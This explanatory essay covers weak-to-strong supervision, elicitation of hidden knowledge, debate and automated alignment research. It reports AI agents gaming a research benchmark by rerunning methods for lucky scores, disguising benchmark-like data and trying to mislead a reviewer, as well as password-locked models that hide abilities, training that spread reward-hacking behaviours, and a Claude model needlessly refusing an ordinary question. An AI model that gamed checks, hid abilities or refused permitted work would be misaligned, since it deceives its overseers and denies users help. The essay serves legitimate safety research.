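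The Llama result is good evidence that earlier training determines how much error a model can tolerate. It does less to separate the readings, because optimists and pessimists agree that a weak signal works best on material the model already knows. The study kept only problems that the model solved in 1 to 15 of 16 tries, so the model could already solve even the graph puzzles some of the time. Rahman and colleagues also cite earlier work in which random or incorrect rewards sometimes helped as much as correct ones, so some of Qwen's gain may have depended little on whether the answers were correct.

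### What if the student can predict its supervisor?

In the original experiments, the students had never practised predicting the small models that supervised them. Researchers could train one student on a million of its supervisor's answers on other subjects, and another on a million answers from a different model of the same accuracy. Both students would then train on the supervisor's labels for a new subject. The optimistic reading predicts similar PGR for the two students, while the pessimistic reading predicts that the student familiar with the supervisor will copy more of the supervisor's errors and have a much lower PGR.

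This would be more realistic than the earlier test, in which the supervisor's opinion appeared in every prompt and PGR fell almost to zero. Researchers could also use people as supervisors, for example by training a student model on a large archive of pupils' exam answers before giving it labels from similar pupils.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models that contained both the truth and a particular person's errors. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, they fine-tuned 96 models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". For example, Bob accepted the answer to an addition problem only if its first digit was one too high.

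"Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models" tests linear probes on models finetuned to answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentions Bob. The probes were trained on correct labels for Alice's prompts and then applied to Bob's. The best method recovered 89% of the AUROC gap between the untruthful and truthful cases, and 75% when the probes were trained only on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones. The correct answer could therefore still be read from the activations while the model was giving Bob's answers, which is encouraging for the optimistic reading.

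But these probes were trained on correct labels for the easy questions. Contrast-consistent search, which uses no labels, recovered only 15% on Bob's hard questions when trained on all the examples. And probes trained on Bob's labels did not switch to the right answers on Alice's prompts, even though the model itself did. The labels seem to have determined which of the two representations a probe found, and a weak supervisor's labels are more like Bob's.

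### Can people point to a concept learned by self-play?

Simple games offer concepts that a network can learn without human examples and that a program can label perfectly. In Nim, players take turns removing objects from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins. A program can determine the winner by writing the heap sizes in binary and counting the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player to move loses against perfect play. Otherwise, that player can force a win. Heaps of 1, 2 and 3 are 01, 10 and 11 in binary, with two ones in each column, so the player to move loses.

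Few casual players know this rule. They could supervise a network that had learned Nim by playing against itself:

1. Players who do not know the rule label positions as winning or losing.
2. Researchers train a probe on the network's activations with these labels, and another with the correct labels.
3. They do the same for a concept the players understand, such as whether one heap is larger than all the others combined, and add errors until both sets of labels are equally accurate.
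4. They repeat everything on an untrained network, to measure how much the probes can learn by themselves.

If the players' labels recover the unfamiliar concept as well as the familiar one, people can use labels to pick out a concept they do not have. If the players' labels recover only the familiar concept, while correct labels recover both, the failure comes from the mismatch between the players' concepts and the network's.

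The probe with correct labels also checks whether the network learned the rule. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) warns that a strong player may not play perfectly, and cites an argument that self-play has particular trouble with games like Nim, where the best move depends on a pattern across the whole board. The experiment is also limited because people eventually managed to state the rule of Nim in one sentence, and a superhuman model's concepts may have no such summary.

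### Can researchers wait for the answers?

Researchers could test the two readings on questions that will only be answered later, such as whether a drug trial will succeed or a published experiment will replicate. They would ask experts to predict several hundred outcomes, train a student on the predictions, and record its answers before any result arrives. They would then compare the student's accuracy with that of its untuned version and the experts' combined forecast. A student that beat both would have drawn on something its supervisors did not know, while one that only matched the combined forecast would have learned to average their opinions.

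Models with early cut-off dates make the wait unnecessary, because the outcomes are already known. Levine and colleagues measured how surprising nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were to their model. Surprise rose after the 1930 cut-off, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. The measurement involved no weak labels, and some of the rise may reflect new vocabulary. But researchers could train the same model on forecasts that people made in 1930 and test it on questions whose answers are now known.

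### Why can elicitation fail silently?

All these experiments need correct answers for grading. A developer supervising a superhuman model would not have them for the questions that matter most, so the developer could not calculate PGR, and elicitation could fail without anyone noticing. Mallen and colleagues argue that it is impractical to run experiments where human experts really struggle, for the same reason: researchers could not measure progress.

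Training measurements may look healthy during such a failure. Rahman and colleagues rewarded models for agreeing with their own most common answer. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model improved on science at first, then collapsed after 500 steps as it settled on a single output, which maximised agreement. The researchers could see the collapse because they had the correct answers, but someone who saw only the reward would have seen a model becoming more consistent.

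Checking a sample of answers helps only if people can judge them, and finding rare failures requires a large sample. If a model misleads its supervisors on one answer in 1,000, the supervisors would need to check about 3,000 random answers to have a 95% chance of finding at least one misleading answer.

### Which partial remedies are there?

Delayed outcomes eventually provide correct answers without relying on anyone's judgement, but they accumulate slowly. Suppose the experts are right on 60% of questions and the developer wants to know whether the student is right on 70%. If it is, each resolved question adds about 0.03 bits of evidence on average, so moving from even odds to 20 to 1 takes around 140 questions. By then the developer may have replaced the model. The questions that resolve within a year may also be easier than those that take decades, and some never resolve, such as whether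 a patient who did not take a drug would have recovered with it.

A developer can get an answer immediately by planting knowledge in a model, training the model to hide it, and checking whether an elicitation method can find it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, models imitated a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password, and a few high-quality demonstrations were often enough to fully elicit the hidden ability. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij et al., 2025) introduced another way to train models to hide abilities, which matters because an elicitation method may succeed against one kind of hiding and fail against another.

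Failing this test is stronger evidence about a method than passing it. Suppose a reliable method finds planted knowledge 95% of the time, and an unreliable one still finds it 60% of the time because planted knowledge is easier to find than knowledge the model learned naturally. If a method is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable at the start, a success raises the probability that it is reliable to 61%, while a failure lowers it to 11%. The developer also has to know the planted fact, so the test cannot cover knowledge that no person has. A weak supervisor also lacks the high-quality demonstrations that unlocked the password-locked models.

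An alarm for unusual activations needs no examples of failure. Mallen and colleagues recorded how probes responded to Alice's easy questions, then measured how far later responses departed from that pattern. The alarm distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones with an AUROC of 0.95. In a superhuman model, however, honest answers to very hard questions may look as unusual as dishonest ones, and the developer would have no labelled cases to set the alarm's threshold.

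Agreement between independent methods is another possible sign of success. Mallen and colleagues note that a method can be useful even if it is no more accurate than existing sources, as long as it makes different errors. Suppose two methods each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, an answer they agree on is right about 94% of the time. With a similarity of 0.5 on the scale that corrects for accuracy, this falls to 86%. If they make all the same errors, it stays at 80%.

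A developer without correct answers cannot tell which of these cases applies, because methods that share many errors also agree more often. Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, which suggests that the problem will grow. Canavan and colleagues combined several elicitation methods, hoping that at least one would find the truth, but the combinations only partly made up for the failures of the separate methods. Disagreement between methods is still a useful warning, since at least one must be wrong, but a mistake they all share produces no warning.

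## How should people supervise models while the question is open?

The right way to supervise a superhuman model depends on what kind of knowledge it has. If the model represents the truth prominently, a weak supervisor's labels may be enough, or developers can train the model to give consistent answers. If it represents the truth but rarely applies it, developers first have to use training to make the right concept more salient. If the knowledge is new or has no human counterpart, labels cannot identify it, and supervisors need help judging the model's work itself.

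The same model may need different supervision methods for different subjects. When there are no correct labels to test whether the model already knows a subject, the cautious choice is to assume that weak labels are not enough.

### Using weak labels only where the model needs them

Weak labels do most harm on questions the student could have answered correctly by itself. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, from November 2025, describes a way to leave those labels out of training:

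1. The researchers ask the strong student questions from another dataset with known answers, and record which ones it gets right.
2. They train it to predict, for each question, the probability that it knows the answer.
3. On the new task, they use the student's own answer when this probability is above 0.8, and the weak label when it is not.
4. They adjust the remaining weak labels slightly towards the labels of similar questions, then train the student on the mixture.

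The adjustment gives 90% of the weight to the original label, so confident labels change little. A weak label of 0.52 whose neighbours average 0.1 becomes 0.478, which changes it from a marginal yes to a marginal no.

The student was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The researchers compared the method with plain fine-tuning and with the confidence loss on three of the language tasks:

| Supervisor and task | PGR, plain fine-tuning | PGR, confidence loss | PGR, selective labels |
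|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, science questions | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| GPT-2, yes-or-no reading questions | 0.04 | −0.11 | 0.15 |
| GPT-2, commonsense reading | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Qwen 1.8B, science questions | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Qwen 1.8B, yes-or-no reading questions | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 1.8B, commonsense reading | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.45 |

The selective method did best in every row, though sometimes by a small margin. On the yes-or-no reading questions with the Qwen supervisor, another training loss reached 0.40. Choosing between labels mattered more than adjusting them. Removing the choice lowered PGR on commonsense reading from 0.45 to 0.21, while removing the adjustment lowered it to 0.38. A multi-task baseline reached 0.30, so some of the gain may have come from the additional training data.

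Predictions of which questions the student will get right have to be reliable on the new task. Suppose the supervisor is right on 70% of questions, and the student's labels replace the supervisor's on the 40% that the student is predicted to get right. If the student is right on 95% of those, the mixed labels are 80% accurate. If it is right on only 60%, they are 66% accurate, which is worse than using the weak labels alone.

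The researchers found that the prediction carried over from science questions to reading, commonsense and mathematics, and from easier questions to harder ones. Training on any of three other datasets gave similar results. But people knew the answers in all of these datasets. A superhuman model could learn to predict when its answers will be right on questions people can answer, and still be overconfident on questions nobody can answer.

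The paper's examples also suggest that the prediction may partly detect whether a proposed answer looks right. The three correct answers all score 99.6%, while the three near misses, such as "acid snow" instead of acid rain, all score around 13%.

### Training a model to agree with itself

Consistency training teaches a model to give the same answer when only irrelevant details of a question change. To reduce sycophancy, for example, a developer can ask the model a question without including a user's opinion and record the answer. The developer then adds an opinion that disagrees with the answer and trains the model to keep its original answer, without needing to know whether it is correct.

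In the automated-research study by Chen and colleagues (August 2026), 98% of the methods that AI agents designed to reduce sycophancy used this kind of training, in which the model learns from its own answers in cases where it had not given in to the user. In two runs with a 2-billion-parameter model, the agents' best methods closed 23% and 29% of the gap between the model's original scores and perfect scores, so the training helped but left most of the sycophancy on these tests.

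Consistency training can at most preserve the answers a model would have given without the distraction. If the model answers 80% of questions correctly by itself and 50% when a user objects, successful training raises the second figure to 80%. On the other 20%, the training makes the model more likely to keep its wrong answer when a user correctly objects.

A model can also be consistently bad. Chen and colleagues cite research in which consistency training reinforced a model's existing misaligned tendencies. So when they worked with an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, they tested for ten kinds of misbehaviour together and rejected any training that made one of them significantly worse.

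### Making a faint concept stand out

When a model has the right concept but does not apply it, developers can make the concept more prominent before training the model on weak labels. Burns and colleagues apparently did this by first training a student model on the text of conversations.

Developers can also describe the concept to the model. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, recalls an experiment in which researchers described an undesirable character. They trained a model on made-up documents about an AI that exploits flaws in reward models in many ways. They then trained the model to show some of those behaviours, and it adopted the others too.

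Hubinger suggests using the same approach for good behaviour. Developers would teach a model about all the qualities they want it to have by training it on documents that describe them, then train it directly on the qualities that are easiest to check. If the qualities are linked in the model's representations, it may acquire the rest without further labels. But someone has to write the documents, so this approach can make a concept salient only if people can describe it.

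Developers could also combine easy labelled cases with a search for consistency. Correct labels on short programs could show the model that the developer means "secure" and not "tidy", and requiring consistency could extend that judgement to long programs. This cannot separate two concepts that give the same labels on every easy case, and such combinations only partly fixed the problem in Canavan and colleagues' tests.

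### Can each model supervise a slightly stronger one?

Training hard against a fixed supervisor can make a model worse. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the alignment research organisation Resolution, gave an example from the board game Go in a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. A program that trains to beat one weak opponent learns tricks that work only against that opponent, and loses badly to a strong one. Irving, a former amateur player, noticed the same effect in his own play after too many games against weaker players.

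Bootstrapping is meant to avoid this by having each model supervise a slightly stronger one, so that the supervisor improves along with the student. Burns and colleagues found that it helped mainly on chess, perhaps because the main difficulty there was the size of the gap between supervisor and student. It did not help on reward modelling, where students recovered little even across small gaps.

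Errors can also pass along the chain. Suppose people's labels are wrong on 30 of every 100 questions. Ten errors are random, and each new model copies half of the random errors in the labels it receives. The other 20 come from a mistaken belief that people share, and each model copies 95% of those. The first model makes 24 errors, the second about 21 and the fifth about 16. By then, nearly all the errors come from the shared belief. The developer would see each model agree more closely with the one before it, and might conclude that the last model's answers were correct.

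Models may also add new errors. If each model corrects 40% of the errors it inherits and adds 2 per 100 questions, the total falls from 30 towards 5. If it corrects only 5%, the total rises towards 40. A developer can measure these rates on questions with known answers, but the rates may change once the models pass human level.

Irving sees a similar uncertainty in AI companies' plans to have models help supervise their successors. A perfectly aligned superintelligence could probably train its earlier versions well, but developers have to work in the other direction, from weaker models to stronger ones. Irving said nobody knows whether this works. A model that starts close enough to good behaviour might guide later models closer still, or a small initial flaw might grow with each round.

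### How can supervisors judge work they do not understand?

People may still be able to judge what a model produces even if its knowledge is new or has no human name. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk from the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a long report on public policy or scientific experiments. Readers who do not understand the science cannot reward a better report, so they need AI to help them assess it. Researchers call this help scalable oversight when they intend it to keep working as models become more capable.

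**Critique** is the simplest form. A second model points out possible faults, and the supervisor checks each one. This helps because confirming a fault is often easier than finding it. In 2024, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4 to criticise code. On code with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. But a critic can miss faults beyond its ability, and it may share the first model's mistakes.

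**Decomposition** splits a task into parts small enough for people to check. A reviewer who cannot follow a million lines of code could check individual functions, with other models summarising how they fit together. But this can miss faults that appear only when the parts interact. Small error rates also add up. If a program divides into 1,000 parts and each check is 99.9% reliable, the chance that every check is right is only about 37%.

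In **debate**, one model argues that the program is safe and another argues that it is not, and training rewards whichever convinces the judge. If the second model knows of a fatal flaw, it can say which half of the code contains the flaw, then which quarter, until the judge has to examine only one line. For a million lines, this takes about 20 rounds, or three if each round divides the remaining code into 100 pieces.

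In June 2026, Irving said that models could manage only a couple of adversarial exchanges before their accuracy declined. People, by comparison, can debate for hours. So current experiments may provide little evidence about debates between superhuman models, which should be able to sustain much longer arguments.

Shorter debates have worked well when the judge lacks only information. In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, two models that had read a story argued for opposite answers to a question about it, before a judge who hadn't read it. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without the debate. Model judges chose it 76% of the time with the debate and 48% without. The judges could have understood the story if they had read it, but people might not be able to understand what a superhuman model knows.

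Debate can also improve the labels in weak-to-strong training. In 2025, Hao Lang and colleagues, who also developed the selective method, had copies of a strong model debate each question. They trained a weak model to judge the questions using the debates, then trained the strong model on the weak model's labels. This worked better than ordinary weak supervision on language tasks, and using several weak models together helped further. The weak model needed correct labels to learn how to use the debates, so the experiment doesn't show whether it could do the same on questions without known answers.

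#### The problem of obfuscated arguments

Debate can fail even if both models are skilled and the judge is careful. Irving described experiments at OpenAI in which Beth Barnes had people debate physics problems in front of a judge who did not know the answers. Barnes found and blocked several winning tricks, but one remained, in which the dishonest debater gave a long, plausible argument with a flaw that neither debater could locate. The honest debater could only reply that there must be a mistake somewhere, and the judge had no reason to believe this claim.

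Suppose such an argument has 1,000 steps and exactly one is wrong. A judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of finding the mistake, so the argument will probably look sound to the judge.

Irving expects this problem to affect other forms of scalable oversight, since any of them may reward a model that can find evidence for a claim more easily than evidence against it. In an online comment, Irving said that later experiments on scalable oversight have been too small, or too weak in other ways, to detect the problem. Their success therefore gives little reason to think the problem is absent.

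Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues (2025) argue in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that debate could solve the problem of rewarding the right behaviour if developers could also solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, obtain good human judgements and guarantee that the models explore enough possible strategies. Irving, a co-author, said a year later that there was still no good solution to obfuscated arguments.

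**Checkable outputs**, where possible, avoid the judge's limits. A developer can ask for a formal proof instead of an explanation, or for a program that reproduces the result, as with the elliptic-curve seeds. This works for knowledge from any source, including knowledge that humans have no name for, as long as someone can state the requirement precisely.

### Can developers hand alignment research to AI?

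AI agents are already good at alignment research when a benchmark can measure success. The agents that reduced ten kinds of bad behaviour for Chen and colleagues ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and trained models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each run worked as follows:

1. Four agents surveyed the research on one kind of failure.
2. Five others proposed training methods, sharing their results with one another.
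3. Before each experiment, a monitor checked that the code did not use test data or copy answers from a stronger model.
4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored it.
5. The agents continued for up to 48 hours, or until their scores stopped improving.

The score was a geometric mean of the improvements on three to five benchmarks, so a large improvement on one could not make up for failure on another. If training closes half the gap on two benchmarks but only 4% on a third, the ordinary average is about 35% and the geometric mean is about 22%. If the third doesn't improve at all, the geometric mean is zero.

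The gains carried over to an unseen benchmark and generally held in longer conversations and in models up to 4.7 times as large. In 74% of the methods, the training data included the small model's own outputs. This fits the idea that much of the gain came from elicitation, since the small models had no stronger model to imitate.

The researchers compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. The people proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting agents with a human idea made no clear difference.

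This comparison favoured the agents, because they could try a method, see its score and improve it, while the people could not revise their proposals. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods each had a random scoring error of about 3 points, the best would appear to be about 8 points better than it was. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods.

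The training also weakened the small models in ways that the checks could miss. They became worse at following precise instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. These drops passed the checks because the test was too small to distinguish a drop from chance unless it exceeded about 11 to 13 points.

A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent reran the same method, hoping to get a better score by chance. In others, an agent disguised training data that copied a benchmark's format or tried to mislead the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported method, but Chen and colleagues point out that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

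Developers can learn little from the agents' success about eliciting knowledge that nobody can check. Chen and colleagues cite an argument that automated researchers could be dangerous on this kind of task, because people's judgement is flawed and they would miss the researchers' errors. They also warn that some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or too rare in weaker models for anyone to have studied. Even the Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher depended on scores calculated from correct answers.

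The experiment in which Claude Sonnet 5 improved an early Claude Opus 4.8 also involved a small gap in ability. The two models scored 156 and 158 on a general capability index from the research group Epoch AI. The experiment is therefore closer to one step of bootstrapping than to people supervising a superhuman model.

Hubinger supports automating alignment research but thinks people still need to work on the hard problems. Automation will be gradual, so people may still be doing much of the research when those problems arrive. Developers also have to align the automated researcher, and they cannot give it useful feedback on a subject they have not studied. If companies are racing, there may be too little time to leave the hard problems until the end.

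Irving's organisation plans to automate theoretical work in particular. An agent can propose a mathematical model of oversight and try to prove that a method works in that model, and a program can check the proof. This gives alignment research some of the reliable feedback that has helped AI improve at mathematics. People would still have to judge whether the model resembled a real superhuman system.

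### How far do researchers trust generalization from human supervision?

Hubinger thinks most current models are fairly well aligned but that developers have not yet faced the hardest part of supervision. When people can read a record of what a model did and recognise a problem, they have a correct answer to train on, but they lack one when the system is smarter than they are. In November 2025, he wrote that people could still understand what models were doing by reviewing it directly. That changed in mathematics within a year, although programs could check many of the results.

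Similarly, Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Jan Leike as saying that alignment is still "on easy mode" because models are not really superhuman.

Hubinger proposes learning to predict generalization before relying on it. Researchers would deliberately train models with known faults and test which training methods remove them. For systems people could no longer evaluate, they would use only methods that had passed such tests. He also wants supervision methods that improve without correct answers, and training that teaches models to report honestly what they know. The artificial faults may be easier to remove than natural ones, as with planted knowledge, but researchers can measure whether a method removes them.

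Irving trusts generalization less than many people at AI companies do. He said that he and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, already disagreed about this at OpenAI around 2018. Amodei expected a model trained on a lot of good behaviour to keep behaving well as it grew. Irving expects a "phase shift" between human and superhuman ability, with no training data from after the shift.

One reason is Irving's experience with Sparrow, a DeepMind model from around 2022. The team had trained it to avoid racist statements when it answered factual questions. After they also trained it on poetry, it still avoided racist statements in its factual answers but readily wrote racist poems. Reed, who interviewed Irving, suggested that a more capable model would not make this mistake. Irving agreed that generalization may improve with ability but thought developers were relying on it too much.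 As an example, he said a recent Claude model had refused to answer an ordinary question about his rental contract because it mistook the question for a cyberattack.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI companies' safety plans, is more pessimistic about the problem as a whole. In an August 2026 debate with Irving (gustaf 2026, *Transcript*), he said he expected current human institutions to be unable to align superintelligence. Irving signalled strong disagreement. Someone can therefore distrust generalization from current models and still think that better methods are achievable.

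Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, expects that better graders and fixes for reward hacking will help for the next few generations of models. According to Patel's summary of their November 2026 interview, he thinks no single current approach is more likely than not to let people control superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will find a solution while they are rapidly improving their successors.

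Christiano also put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development does not slow down. On that timescale, developers could not wait several years to learn from real outcomes whether weak supervision had worked. Irving added in June that the methods that work may be slower and more expensive than those that do not, so competing companies would find them hard to adopt without some coordination by governments.
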